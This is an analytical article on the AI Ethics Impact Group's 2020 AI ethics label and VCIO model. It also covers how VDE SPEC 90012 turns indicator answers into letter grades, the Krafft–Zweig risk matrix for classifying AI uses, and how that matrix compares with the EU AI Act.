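# The AI Ethics Impact Group's AI ethics label and VCIO model

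## What the 2020 report proposed

The AI ethics label is a proposed rating for artificial intelligence systems, similar to the European Union's energy label for fridges and light bulbs. Each system would receive separate letter grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The grades come from a method called the VCIO model, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*, a working paper by 17 authors, presented both the label and the method in April 2020.

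VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group. VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, has 36,000 members and represents Germany in several European and international bodies that write technical standards. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that works as a think tank, had published nine principles for the design of algorithms a year before the report. The other authors came from universities and research institutes in Darmstadt, Kaiserslautern, Karlsruhe, Stuttgart and Tübingen, and from the think tank iRights.Lab.

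The AI Ethics Impact Group began work in October 2019 and finished while the European Commission was collecting comments on its White Paper on AI, a first sketch of future regulation, according to the University of Tübingen's *From principles to practice* (2020). The group chose this timing deliberately. In *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, an account by HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre that took part, project leader Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE says the group had been talking to Commission staff for months. The group wanted a standard and a law that referred to it.

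### Guidelines that nobody could check

By 2020, companies, governments and research groups had published well over a hundred sets of ethical principles for AI. Nearly all included privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The group complained that developers could not learn what to build from these principles, and inspectors could not learn what to look for.

Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, catalogued more than 160 guidelines for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch and found enforcement mechanisms in only a fraction of them. CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI* puts the number at ten. Hagendorff (2019), a member of the AI Ethics Impact Group, compared 21 prominent guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and concluded that they mostly fail to change what engineers do. He relied on an experiment by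 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, who asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to make ethical decisions drawn from software work. They found no statistically significant difference between the answers of participants who had seen the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, and those who had not.

Vagueness, missing enforcement and indifferent engineers are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others. The group tried to fix the vagueness. It counted on regulators and buyers to provide enforcement by adopting the tool.

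The group saw three obstacles to turning a principle into a usable check. The first was that values depend on context. A system for the courts needs more privacy and fairness than one that organises a production line, reliability may matter most in medicine, and cultures rank values differently. The group therefore proposed a rating that describes a system without regard to its use, so that people can agree on how transparent a system is even if they disagree about how transparent it should be. A separate risk matrix helps regulators decide how good the grades must be for a particular use.

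AI systems also work inside organisations, whose goals and habits shape the results as much as the code does. Even if a bank uses an explainable model, a rejected loan applicant learns the reason only if the bank passes the explanation on. So the rating covers the procedures around a system as well as its technical properties. The group thought that relying on procedures alone would invite "fig leaf behaviour" from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Andreas Kaminski, a philosopher at HLRS and co-author of the report, described two other approaches that the group had rejected: ethical rules written into the algorithm itself, on which he expected no international agreement, and advisory boards inside companies, which could easily become a formality.

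The remaining obstacle is that different groups need different things from such a framework. Vendors want little extra work, developers want plain instructions, purchasing departments want to compare offers, and citizens want something they can understand immediately. The report proposed the label to meet these needs, with letter ratings for people in a hurry and detailed tables for everyone else.

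### Four levels and a lake

In an interview with the University of Stuttgart, Kaminski credited the method behind the tables to the philosopher Christoph Hubig, another of the 17 authors. In this method, a value is a general ethical concern that should guide action, and a criterion defines when a value is fulfilled or violated. People usually cannot observe directly whether a criterion holds, so they need an indicator, which in the group's tables is a question. The observables are the graded answers to that question.

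Hubig uses a lake as an example. In a community that values sustainability, and more specifically water quality, residents who drink from the lake will judge it by the criterion of drinking-water quality, while those who fish in it will judge it by whether the water sustains the fish's food chain. The phosphate level is an indicator for both criteria, but a low level is good for drinking and bad for the fishery. The two groups can therefore accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether the lake is in good condition.

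One criterion under transparency is disclosure of where the data sets come from. An indicator for it is whether the developers have documented the data's origin. The best observable is comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with version control. A middle one is logging by an intermediary, such as the data supplier, and the worst is no documentation.

The AI Ethics Impact Group insisted that the lower levels of the model cannot be deduced from the higher ones. A commitment to sustainability, for example, does not establish that resource depletion is the right criterion. Someone has to propose it and defend it against alternatives, and the choice of indicator then depends partly on which data exist. Because each step down requires a new judgement about what matters, the group wanted people to negotiate every step, with scientific and technical advice, rather than agree on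 the values and leave the details to technicians.

The history of tobacco suggests that the lowest level, the observables, needs care even though only measurement seems to remain there. In *Indicator Politics*, Böschen (2025) draws on Hubig's scheme but uses "observables" to mean methods of testing. He points out that there was agreement on the criterion, protecting people from health hazards, and on the indicator, whether smoking causes cancer. The industry disputed the observables instead, calling for the highest standard of evidence, which researchers needed about fifty years to meet. A company that dislikes an AI rating could similarly dispute the definition of "comprehensive" logging.

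Values can still conflict after negotiation. The group expected regulators to rank competing values for each kind of use, in talks with the people affected, or users to rank them by their own preferences. It also suggested breaking ties by considering whether a decision narrows people's later options and whether it leaves them able to judge their own decisions afterwards. Both considerations are sensible, but neither is precise enough to set a specific limit.

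Much of the negotiating remained to be done in April 2020. The AI Ethics Impact Group had written indicators and observables for only three of the six values (transparency, justice and accountability), and it described even these as work in progress, too sparse for direct use. It described privacy, reliability and environmental sustainability but provided no tables for them.

### The six values

The label would show the six values side by side, with a letter for each and no overall grade. An A would mean complete or nearly complete fulfilment. The group suggested five to seven levels, with G as the lowest possible letter, so that buyers could tell systems apart without studying the scale. The Bertelsmann Stiftung stressed that the label was not a yes/no seal of quality. A buyer could see, for example, that a system did well on privacy but badly on energy use.

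The report defines four of the values in mostly familiar terms. Transparency means that the people who use a system, and the people it affects, can understand the data, the model and the individual outputs. Accountability means that identifiable persons or institutions take on duties in advance and answer for damage afterwards, if necessary without proof of fault, for instance through insurance. Privacy concerns control over personal data and requires organisations to collect it for a stated purpose, seek consent before using it for another, and let people correct or delete it. Reliability means that a system performs as its makers intended and withstands errors and attacks, so this value covers both safety and cybersecurity.

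Justice is broader than the fairness that most guidelines ask for. It covers discrimination, such as unequal treatment by gender, age or ethnic origin, and also the treatment of workers who label training data by hand. Specialised companies, especially in Asia, do much of this click work, and they often exclude their workers from a minimum wage and other labour rights. Few ethics frameworks of the time counted such labour as part of the product. The group's table does, but only one of its 18 justice indicators concerns working conditions, and it covers only whether anyone has evaluated them. A company can give the best answer by commissioning an external evaluation, even if the evaluation finds that its labellers work in miserable conditions.

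Environmental sustainability is an obligation to preserve the living conditions of future generations. For AI, this means efficient data centres, models that need less power, and hardware that owners can repair instead of discarding. The group would also count a system's benefits, such as helping to detect illegal logging.

The group chose these six because it wanted values that are basic requirements for preventing harm and serving public welfare, and that people can put into practice. It wrote that it had built on a meta-analysis of relevant publications, and a footnote there cites Hagendorff's comparison of guidelines, which counted how many of them discussed each issue. His counts closely fit the label's choice of values.

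| Value on the label | Nearest category in Hagendorff's count | Guidelines, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Privacy protection | 17 |
| Accountability | Accountability | 17 |
| Justice | Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 17 |
| Transparency | Transparency, openness | 15 |
| Reliability | Safety, cybersecurity | 15 |
| Environmental sustainability | Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 |
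| None | Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 |

The label's values correspond to the six most frequent categories. Human oversight, the seventh, appears only as a factor in the risk matrix. The sixth match is loose, because guidelines often praised AI for helping to create a sustainable society, but Hagendorff found only one that discussed its hidden burdens, such as click work and energy use. The label's two unusual features thus come from his list of what the guidelines had left out.

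### Two objections from 2024

In *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024), Corrêa, Santos and colleagues called the VCIO model a valid contribution but found two weaknesses in it. They borrowed from the model for their own method, which combines impact questionnaires with practical recommendations.

One of their objections was that the source of the six values and the parameters of the meta-analysis behind them are unclear. They are right about the source, but the parameters are in the work cited in the footnote. Hagendorff named the databases he searched, considered only documents up to five years old, explained his exclusions, and counted an issue only where a guideline discussed it explicitly. The group never explained how it got from his count to its six values. It stated no cut-off and did not explain why it narrowed "common good, sustainability,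 well-being" to the environment. The Bertelsmann Stiftung added to the confusion by attributing the six values to a meta-analysis of more than 100 guidelines, although Hagendorff's preprint covers 21 and the published version covers 22.

Corrêa and colleagues base their own method on a review of 200 documents, from which they drew 17 principles. That base is wider and better documented, but counting more documents would not solve a problem that Hagendorff himself had raised. He observed that the issues guidelines mention most are those for which engineers have technical fixes or can develop them. A group that selects values by how often they are mentioned, and then by whether people can put them into practice, is likely to favour easily measured values at both steps.

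The other objection, that organisations impose the risk requirements on themselves, does not match the design in the 2020 report. Corrêa and colleagues argued that companies, users or governments may set the minimum, and that without an objective measure of risk the whole exercise may become moot. Under the report's proposal, regulators decide which uses fall into which risk class and forbid AI altogether in the highest. A footnote also floats the idea of requiring an independent assessment for grades A to D and letting manufacturers declare only E to G themselves.

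The objection is still fair as a description of what would happen until a regulator adopted the scheme. None had, and for that situation the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended the VCIO model as a basis for voluntary commitments, which would let a company choose its own requirements or none. Corrêa and colleagues are in much the same position. They want outside auditors to run their method, but concede that companies may not adopt frameworks of this kind unless regulators support them.

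### What each user was meant to do

Manufacturers would consider a product's likely uses before deciding where to sell it. They could stay with applications that raise no ethical concerns, or work towards good grades and enter more sensitive markets, where the group hoped a recognised rating would be a commercial advantage. Developers could use the tables earlier, as a list of things to build and document.

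An organisation buying a system would start with a short checklist. For a purely industrial application with no significant effect on people's lives, the process would end there. Otherwise, the organisation would assess the intended use in full, and its purchasing department would write the required grades into the specification. Buyers would be able to filter product catalogues by grade, much as shoppers filter fridges by energy class.

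Regulators could require a label and minimum grades for only the riskier uses. The grades would need legal force for this, so the group asked the Commission to prepare legislation giving the framework a status similar to the energy label's. It also asked for clearer wording on labels in the White Paper, which it thought could allow simple kitemarks.

Consumers, who had the least to do, would compare the letters on competing products and decide what was acceptable to them or worth paying more for. Kaminski told the University of Stuttgart that anyone who wished could see the details behind the letters, and he expected this to give companies a reason to improve their algorithms. Everyone else would rely on the legal minimum.

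## From a value to a letter grade

Rating a system for transparency begins with a table of questions. The table that the AI Ethics Impact Group drew up in 2020 has three criteria: disclosure of where the data sets come from, disclosure of the model's properties, and accessibility. The criteria have 12 indicators between them. Some concern the technology, such as whether anyone can inspect the model for weaknesses, and others concern the organisation around it, such as whether an authority exists to settle disputes over disclosure.

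One of the 12 questions is who has access to information about the data sets and the model. The possible answers, from best to worst, are everyone, all people directly affected, only intermediaries (such as regulators, watchdogs, researchers and courts), and nobody. The assessor (whoever carries out the rating) picks the answer that fits and goes on to the next question.

After answering every question, an assessor would have 12 answers but no letter grades. The group shaded the possible answers from dark for the best to light for the worst, but it did not match the shades to grades, and the number of possible answers varied from three to six per question. For example, nobody had decided whether access for all affected people earned a B or a C. Draft tables also existed for only three of the six values, so nobody could have issued a complete label in 2020.

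### School grades or water quality

The AI Ethics Impact Group compared two rules for combining many answers into one letter grade. Under an averaging rule, good answers offset bad ones, as when a pupil with a D in one maths test and a B in another ends up with a C. Under a minimum-requirements rule, a system earns a grade only if every indicator reaches the level set for that grade. Water quality ratings work this way, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level.

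The group recommended minimum requirements because it regarded every indicator as a necessary condition for an ethical system, so meeting one cannot make up for failing another. Its example was a company that checks a system for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds. The effect is the same as if the company had never checked, so the good answer about checking should not raise the grade.

This is convincing for bias but less so for some other rows of the group's tables. If everyone can see and understand a system's data and model, the system is hardly opaque just because no authority exists to settle disputes over disclosure. The group allowed that a widely used and tested model might need no further testing, and that indicators can compensate for one another or have "killer" effects, where one result beyond an agreed limit decides the matter. It did not explain how compensation fits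 with the claim that indicators cannot offset each other.

Minimum requirements also give a company little reason to exceed them. If a product has a B for transparency, raising a single indicator to an A leaves the label unchanged. The group suggested adding a plus sign to the letter when a certain number of indicators are better than the grade requires. A plus would reward the extra work, but shoppers would have more grades to tell apart, and the group wanted to keep the scale short.

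Someone still has to set the minimums for each grade. Negotiators could give each answer its own letter, and the simplest rule would then be that the weakest indicator determines the value's grade. Or they could decide, grade by grade, which answer is needed on every indicator. A B for transparency might then require good documentation of the data but allow a weaker answer on hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. The report's diagrams attach letters directly to the answers, which fits the weakest-indicator rule, but the text does not confirm that rule, so it remains an assumption, though a natural one.

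### VDE SPEC 90012

VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), supplied the missing letter grades in complete rating tables for five values, with 15 criteria and 53 indicators. VDE published it on 25 April 2022.

Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the work, and Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE led it. Of the 17 experts in the project group, ten worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or the testing company TÜV Süd. The rest came from universities, research institutes and iRights.Lab, and five of them, including Hubig and Hagendorff, had co-written the 2020 report. That report had called for extensive negotiation with all stakeholders, but VDE's rules for a SPEC do not require all of them to take part. VDE published no draft beforehand, and the list of experts includes no consumer organisation.

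| Value | Criteria, with the number of indicators in each | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data sets (2), documentation of the system's operation (2), intelligibility (4), accessibility (4) | 12 |
| Accountability | Processes in the life cycle (4), liability (2), human oversight (5) | 11 |
| Privacy | Processing of data (1), protection of personal data (3), consent and information (4) | 8 |
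| Fairness | Fairness during development (7), working and supply-chain conditions (2), ecological sustainability (3) | 12 |
| Reliability | Robustness by design (8), robustness in operation (2) | 10 |

Justice became fairness, and environmental sustainability became a criterion of fairness instead of having its own letter grade. Human oversight, which was not on the 2020 label, became a criterion of accountability.

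The consortium also changed the answers. For access to a system's documentation, "everyone" still earns an A. The second-best answer in 2020 was "all people directly affected", which the consortium has removed. The second-best answer is now operators, authorities and intermediaries such as watchdogs and researchers, possibly under a non-disclosure agreement. A separate indicator covers whether the explanations affected people receive make sense to them.

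Strehlitz points out in *Trust in AI* (2022), an article in VDE's magazine, that developers can use the tables to see what would raise a fairness rating from E to A. The requirements are mostly procedural. For an A, developers must define fairness together with marginalised groups, adopt metrics that match the definition, analyse the data for bias and document the trade-offs. None of the seven indicators on fairness during development measures how large the remaining differences between groups are. The 2020 table had at least one answer about results. Its best answer on training data was that the company ensured, among other things, demographic parity, meaning that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate.

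### Averages of averages

The consortium reversed the 2020 recommendation and gave no reason. In the scheme Hauschke and Hildebrandt describe, each letter stands for a number of penalty points, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the points of the indicators under a criterion and rounds to a whole number to get the criterion's letter. The same calculation across the criteria gives the value's letter. For example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, a B.

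Anchor indicators can override the average. The whole criterion gets a G if a negative anchor (a necessary condition) is graded G, and an A if a positive anchor (a sufficient condition) is graded A. At any other grade, an anchor counts like an ordinary indicator.

The rating tables mark only one positive anchor, the anonymity of the data. If a company can justify its claim that a data set contains no personal data, it gets an A for protecting personal data, and the two indicators on extraction and attacks no longer matter. This is sensible, since there is no personal data to extract. But the tables mark no negative anchors, which could have preserved part of the minimum-requirements rule.

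The older logic still applies within single indicators. If a product contains several data sets or models, the worst of them sets the indicator's grade. A well-documented data set therefore cannot make up for a badly documented one, although a well-designed interface still can.

Assessors may also leave out indicators that do not apply and divide by the number that remain. The tables mark nine as skippable: five on human oversight, three on consent and the position of affected people, and one on outside workers who label data. Each oversight indicator applies to only one of three arrangements, in which a human makes the final decision, can intervene in every decision, or monitors the system as it runs. As the conditions are worded, a system with no human oversight could skip all five, and the SPEC contains no rule for a criterion whose indicators are all skipped.

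### A transparency rating with one gap

Suppose a developer has recorded in full who collected its data and how, but has never analysed whether there is enough data, whether it suits the intended use, or whether it could introduce bias. The developer then gets an A and a G on the two indicators for documentation of data sets. It has also documented the system's operation completely and chosen the most intelligible model available. It gets a B because users can understand individual decisions but not the system's whole logic, and another B because it has tested its explanations on only some of the groups affected. It gets top marks on every indicator for access.

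| Criterion | Indicator grades | Average score | Criterion grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data sets | A, G | 3 | D |
| Documentation of operation | A, A | 0 | A |
| Intelligibility | A, B, A, B | 0.5, rounded to 1 | B |
| Accessibility | A, A, A, A | 0 | A |

The four criteria have 3, 0, 1 and 0 points, an average of exactly 1, so the system gets a B for transparency. If the weakest indicator set the grade, the system would get a G.

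Neither letter describes the system well. Buyers who see a G can't tell that 11 of the 12 answers are good or excellent. With so many indicators, the strict rule would probably also push many decent products to the bottom of the scale, where buyers could no longer compare them. If the system gets a B, the grade doesn't show that nobody has looked for bias in the data. This seems the worse mistake for a label aimed at people in a hurry, because a B gives them less reason than a G to ask questions.

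In the lecture slides *Operationalising Trust*, Hallensleben (2023) used documentation of the data's origin as his example of a negative anchor, although the published table does not mark it as one. If the developer had analysed its data thoroughly but kept no record of where it came from, the anchor would lower documentation of data sets from D to G. The value would then average 1.75 points, which would lower its grade only from B to C.

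This happens because an anchor controls only its own criterion, and the next step averages a failure there with better results elsewhere. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand discuss this weakness in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). Hillerbrand also co-wrote the 2020 report. They argue that a D may already count as failure on an anchor, and that such a failure may have to determine the grade of the whole value. In their invented example, a robot that scouts radioactive danger zones gets a D for its defences against attack because its makers have only partly defined the security measures. Their version of the model has extra levels between values and criteria, and after averaging across those levels, the value at the top, well-being, gets a B. If the failure determined the value's grade, well-being would get a D.

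They would not apply this rule everywhere. If the robot recognised 95% of most people but only 50% of people of colour, they think it reasonable to fail the robot on justice altogether, since lives depend on it. If an app for swapping faces in private photos worked less well across different skin colours, they can see a case for averaging the failure with the other grades. So they want to define the anchors separately for each system and use.

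That would stop averages from hiding dangerous failures, but a B on one product would no longer mean the same as a B on another. The 2020 design avoided this problem by rating the system first and judging its use separately. This works only if the letter still shows serious failures. Otherwise, a regulator who requires a B for some use cannot reject a system whose G was averaged into a B.

### Privacy and fairness under the same rule

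All criteria under a value count equally, so a question can carry great weight if it is the only one in its criterion. For example, one privacy criterion contains only the question of whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The only possible grades are A for yes and G for no. This answer makes up a third of the privacy grade, while each of the seven indicators on fairness during development makes up a twenty-first of the fairness grade.

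A compliant company therefore cannot score below E for privacy. Even with a G for both other criteria, it gets 0, 6 and 6 points, an average of 4. Compliance is a legal duty, yet it raises the worst possible product by two grades, so only companies that break the law can get an F or G. More troubling, a company that violates the GDPR but earns an A for the other two criteria averages 2 points and gets a C. Making the compliance question a negative anchor would not change this grade, because its criterion is already a G.

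Sustainability has a similar effect on fairness. A developer gets a G for ecological sustainability if it trains its system in data centres with less than 20% renewable energy, publishes no report on energy use and does not know where its electronic waste goes. With an A for the other two criteria, it still gets a C for fairness. A developer that ignores fairness during development but does perfectly on labour and the environment also gets a C. A buyer looking at the label cannot tell the two products apart. The 2020 label, which had a separate letter for the environment, would have shown the difference.

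A system can get an A for fairness despite a G on one indicator. If its developer never analyses its data for harmful bias but gets top marks on the other 11 indicators, fairness during development averages 0.86 points, which rounds to 1, a B. The three fairness criteria then average 0.33, which rounds to 0, an A. The SPEC's instruction to round "to the next integer" could also mean always rounding up, which would make the fairness grade a B. The transparency, privacy and sustainability examples give the same grades on either reading.

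### Who does the rating

The wording of the answers often leaves the assessor a lot of discretion. The tables give percentages for renewable energy, where 80% earns a C and 60% a D, but the difference between an A and a B on human oversight can be whether users understand the system with "no effort" or "little effort". A company that grades its own product has an incentive to choose the higher grade in such cases.

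The AI Ethics Impact Group tentatively suggests requiring independent assessment for grades A to D and allowing self-declaration only for E to G. This would limit cheating, since no company could award itself anything better than an E, but companies would need an outside audit for almost every grade worth advertising.

The SPEC does not prescribe who should do the assessment. *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes the SPEC as suitable for both self-declaration and third-party certification. In the process Hallensleben sketched in 2023, a company would sign a licence agreement and register its product, then either evaluate the product in-house or hire an approved certification institution to audit it against the SPEC. His sketch does not tie either route to particular grades, so a company could apparently give its own product an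 A.

The SPEC also lets suppliers prove grades for components such as data sets or models, and the manufacturer of the finished product may adopt these grades without checking them again. If a supplier grades its component too generously, the error carries over to every product that contains the component.

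## Deciding which grades a use requires

Someone has to decide whether a system's grades are good enough for a particular use. The AI Ethics Impact Group gives the example of software that estimates how likely a convicted criminal is to reoffend. Courts and parole boards might use it to decide who stays in prison, and other officials might use it to plan support for people after release. The software would have the same six grades in both uses, but a court might need better ones because a mistake there can keep someone in prison for years, while one in planning support may only lead to the wrong kind of help.

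The group thought it impossible to write separate requirements for every use, just as a criminal code cannot list a sentence for every conceivable case. It therefore sorted uses into five classes, with stricter requirements for riskier ones.

Rating and use are harder to separate than the example suggests. The group wanted to settle the grades before anyone uses a system, but its accountability table includes the questions of whether the operating institution has assigned responsibilities and whether there is an ombudsperson. A court and a probation service could give different answers for the same software, so at least the accountability grade would need a new assessment for each operator.

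### Harm and dependence

The classes come from a risk matrix in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), a study that Krafft and Zweig, computer scientists in Kaiserslautern, wrote for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. Krafft also co-wrote the 2020 report. Krafft and Zweig opposed an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms modelled on the organisations that test German cars, because they thought nobody could approve a decision-making system without knowing its social setting.

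The horizontal axis of the matrix shows how much harm a system could do. In the 2020 version, this depends on the system's effects on fundamental rights, equality and social justice, on the number of people affected, and on the consequences for society as a whole. Harm to society can be hard to see in any single decision. Krafft and Zweig cite a survey of airline passengers who had not paid extra to sit together. On Ryanair, 35% sat apart from their group, compared with 18% on average. This seemed only an annoyance until the Royal Aeronautical Society pointed out that separated families would try to reach each other in an evacuation, which could slow everyone's escape.

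The group refused to calculate harm by multiplying damage by its probability. If going out without an umbrella before a storm carries a 90% chance of one unit of damage, and a nuclear accident has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 900,000 units, both products are 0.9, but few people would treat the two risks alike. The group reasoned that very large losses are unacceptable even when unlikely, because they can threaten a society's ability to act at all.

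The vertical axis shows how much people depend on the decision, which has three factors:

- **Control** is whether a human stands between the system's output and its effect. An online shopper decides whether to buy a recommended product, but nobody intervenes when a machine shuts down a nuclear power station in an emergency.
- **Switchability** is whether people can change to another system or avoid the decision altogether. Monopolies, including those of the state, make this harder.
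- **Redress** is whether people can challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time.

One factor can make up for another. German taxpayers cannot choose a different tax authority, and by 2019 some states were checking tax returns automatically. But Krafft and Zweig note that anyone who objects can have a human official look at the case.

### One algorithm in five places

The AI Ethics Impact Group placed five uses of the same recommendation algorithm on the matrix. In order of rising risk, the uses are clothing adverts, search results, job adverts, election adverts, and access to medicines or therapies. Krafft and Zweig had already assigned the first four to classes 0 to 3. The requirements accumulate, so a class 3 system must also meet those of classes 1 and 2.

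| Class | Example | What the class adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clothing adverts | No rating required; an investigation only if someone suspects harm |
| 1 | Search results | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision |
| 2 | Job adverts | Full disclosure of the input data to an audience chosen by the regulator, and results from which authorities can recalculate the system's quality |
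| 3 | Election adverts | Only decisions that humans can understand; experts must be able to check the data, the learning procedure and the results |
| 4 | Autonomous weapons | No AI permitted |

Clothing adverts are in class 0 because a bad suggestion does little damage and customers can easily go to another shop. The class for search results is based on a study in which more than 4,000 people donated their Google results before the German election of 2017. It found hardly any personalisation. If Google began to tailor results more closely to each user's views, the risk would rise and the class might have to change. Job adverts are in class 2 mainly because an algorithm might discriminate, for instance by showing some jobs only to young people. An algorithm that distributes election adverts could favour some parties and neglect others.

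The group did not give a class for access to medicines. For a related use, adverts for medical services, Krafft and Zweig suggested that it might be better to avoid learning systems entirely, because vulnerable people could be steered towards untested treatments. Later in 2020, Krafft, Zweig and König published a journal version of the matrix online, *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*. It put breast cancer detection in class 3, so medicine is evidently too broad a category for a single class.

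The 2019 version of class 4 allowed a system if its overall benefit provably outweighed the risk. The 2020 report dropped this exception, but a developer could still redesign a system to reduce the harm or the dependence enough for it to fall into class 3.

### Where the lines are

The AI Ethics Impact Group strongly recommended that regulators take scientific advice when they assign uses to classes. Krafft and Zweig had proposed workshops where consumer advocates, companies, politicians and lawyers would place examples together, and they expected disagreement. They put the citizen score China was then planning in the most dangerous corner of the matrix, but acknowledged that the Chinese government would see large social benefits and place it much further to the left.

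Neither version gives numerical thresholds, specifies how many people make a "high number", or explains how to weigh a serious effect on a few people against a slight effect on millions. Krafft and colleagues defend this, arguing that a risk matrix is not meant to set hard thresholds and that regulators must examine each case in detail anyway. This is reasonable for a tool that structures a discussion. However, the 2020 report also calls for a classification precise and quick enough to give companies legal certainty. A company near the line between classes 0 and 1 could not tell whether it needed a rating.

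Another difficulty is that the description of class 3 includes any system used without the knowledge of the people affected, as well as systems with very high potential damage. Taken literally, this would move a shop's system for personalising clothing adverts from class 0 to class 3 if the shop didn't tell its customers about it. The group is very unlikely to have intended this, since it expected most AI systems to fall into class 0.

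The names of the axes vary, even within the 2020 report. It uses "vulnerability" for the harm axis in its diagrams and for the dependence axis in its text, and elsewhere calls dependence "exposure". The slides *AI Ethics*, presented in June 2020 by Hauer and Hustedt, two of the report's authors, make the second axis the individual's freedom of action, which falls as dependence rises. In 2019 the second axis had been the possibility of getting a second assessment. Krafft and colleagues call it the "scope for agency loss", the room a system has to act against the legitimate interests of the people it affects.

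These names do not all refer to the same thing. A patient may depend completely on a diagnostic system that has been tested so thoroughly that it is unlikely to go wrong. Testing could lower the risk on the journal version's axis but would make no difference on the 2020 axis. The 2020 axis suits the label better because reliability already has its own grade.

### At least a B

In one example the AI Ethics Impact Group gives of how a class could translate into grades, a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value. Suppose a job site wants to buy the system from the earlier transparency example, which got a B under the averaging rule but would get a G if its weakest indicator set the grade. The system would meet the transparency requirement only under the averaging rule.

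The stricter result is better here because the developer had never checked whether its data could introduce bias, and possible discrimination is the main reason job adverts are in class 2. The fairness grade might not reveal the problem either, since a developer can skip the bias analysis and still average an A.

The group did not say which grades classes 1 and 3 might need. It allowed the minimum grade to differ between values and between fields such as medicine and mobility, and the later VDE SPEC 90012 sets no minimum levels. Most of the demands in the classes are specific duties, such as disclosing the input data, and a letter grade for a whole value cannot show whether a company has fulfilled one of them. A regulator who cares about one duty would do better to require a certain answer to the matching indicator.

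Krafft and Zweig were able to check real companies against the duties without using letter grades. Google came fairly close to meeting the class 1 duties, since it published more than 150 pages on how its human evaluators judge search results, but it said very little about its learning method. For the job site StepStone, the two found no published information on the training data or on how the company measured quality, so it would have failed class 2.

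### When values conflict

A system may not be able to get a B for every value if improving one grade lowers another. For example, outside researchers need the records the reoffending software was trained on to check it for bias, but these contain intimate details about convicted people, so making the software more transparent can reduce their privacy.

The AI Ethics Impact Group left the ranking of values to regulators or users. Leaving it to users works when someone is choosing a phone app, but in a courtroom the user is the court, and the defendant has no say in which software it uses.

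The group described two strategies for the ranking. The first is based on urgency, meaning which problem would make further action difficult if it stayed unsolved. The second uses the group's two tie-breakers, option values (people's later choices) and legacy values (their ability to judge their own decisions).

For the reoffending software, option values support both publishing the records and keeping them secret. Publication would narrow the later options of former prisoners, because employers and landlords could look up the records. If they were secret, defendants could not contest a wrong score and might stay in prison because of it. Legacy values favour openness, since judges cannot evaluate their decisions if they don't know what the score is based on. But the report doesn't explain how much weight this should have against the harm to former prisoners. Two regulators could apply both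 ideas conscientiously and reach opposite rankings, so the ideas are useful for raising questions in a negotiation but can't settle it.

The duties in the matrix offer a more practical way to resolve the conflict between privacy and transparency. If only a panel of experts sees the records, researchers can check for bias without revealing them to anyone's future landlord, and nobody has to decide which value matters more.

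Some conflicts have no such solution. Krafft and colleagues point out that a tool that predicts reoffending can keep a harmless person in prison or release a dangerous one. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. According to Krafft and Zweig, the American tool COMPAS was wrong for 80% of the offenders it rated as having a high risk of violent reoffending. An audit can establish this figure, but it can't determine how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one violent crime. Krafft and colleagues doubt that regulators can easily settle such questions and see strong reasons to involve the people concerned.

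### The white paper and the AI Act

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published two months before the group's report, had only two levels, high-risk and low-risk. According to *High-risk AI*, by the law firm CMS, a high-risk application had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use had to be risky too. Exceptional cases such as facial recognition could count as high-risk in any sector, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

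The AI Ethics Impact Group called this an oversimplification. It proposed four or five levels and a few criteria that apply across all sectors, which would make a list of sectors mostly unnecessary. Election adverts on a social network support its case, because they belong to none of the sectors the Commission gave as examples and so would have counted as low-risk unless someone made an exception. The Scottish Government's response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, found the two-part test clear but warned that its simplicity could cause trouble in complex cases. The matrix can accommodate complex cases but gives companies less certainty about the result.

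The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more than two categories. It bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems. It also requires companies to disclose some uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and imposes few duties on most other systems. General-purpose models have separate rules. A high-risk system may also have to meet the disclosure duties, so these are not really a step between low and high risk, although diagrams often show the Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk, much like the matrix.

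The five uses show how much coarser the Act is than the matrix. Its high-risk list includes systems that target job adverts, systems intended to influence how people vote, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. The matrix spreads these uses over at least two classes, but the Act applies the same set of duties to all of them. Clothing adverts and ordinary search results are not on the list. The reoffending software would be high-risk in court and probably in reintegration planning too, so the distinction the group used to introduce its second step would largely disappear. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, the group's example for class 4, because it excludes military systems.

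The matrix and the Act are closer in their criteria. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether a human can override the system, whether people can opt out, and how easily someone can correct the outcome. Nearly every factor on the matrix's two axes has a counterpart among these criteria. In *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme notes that the EU proposal rests on the idea of criticality, a measure of a system's dangers in a specific context, and that several earlier schemes had used it too. The similarity therefore does not show that the matrix influenced the Act.

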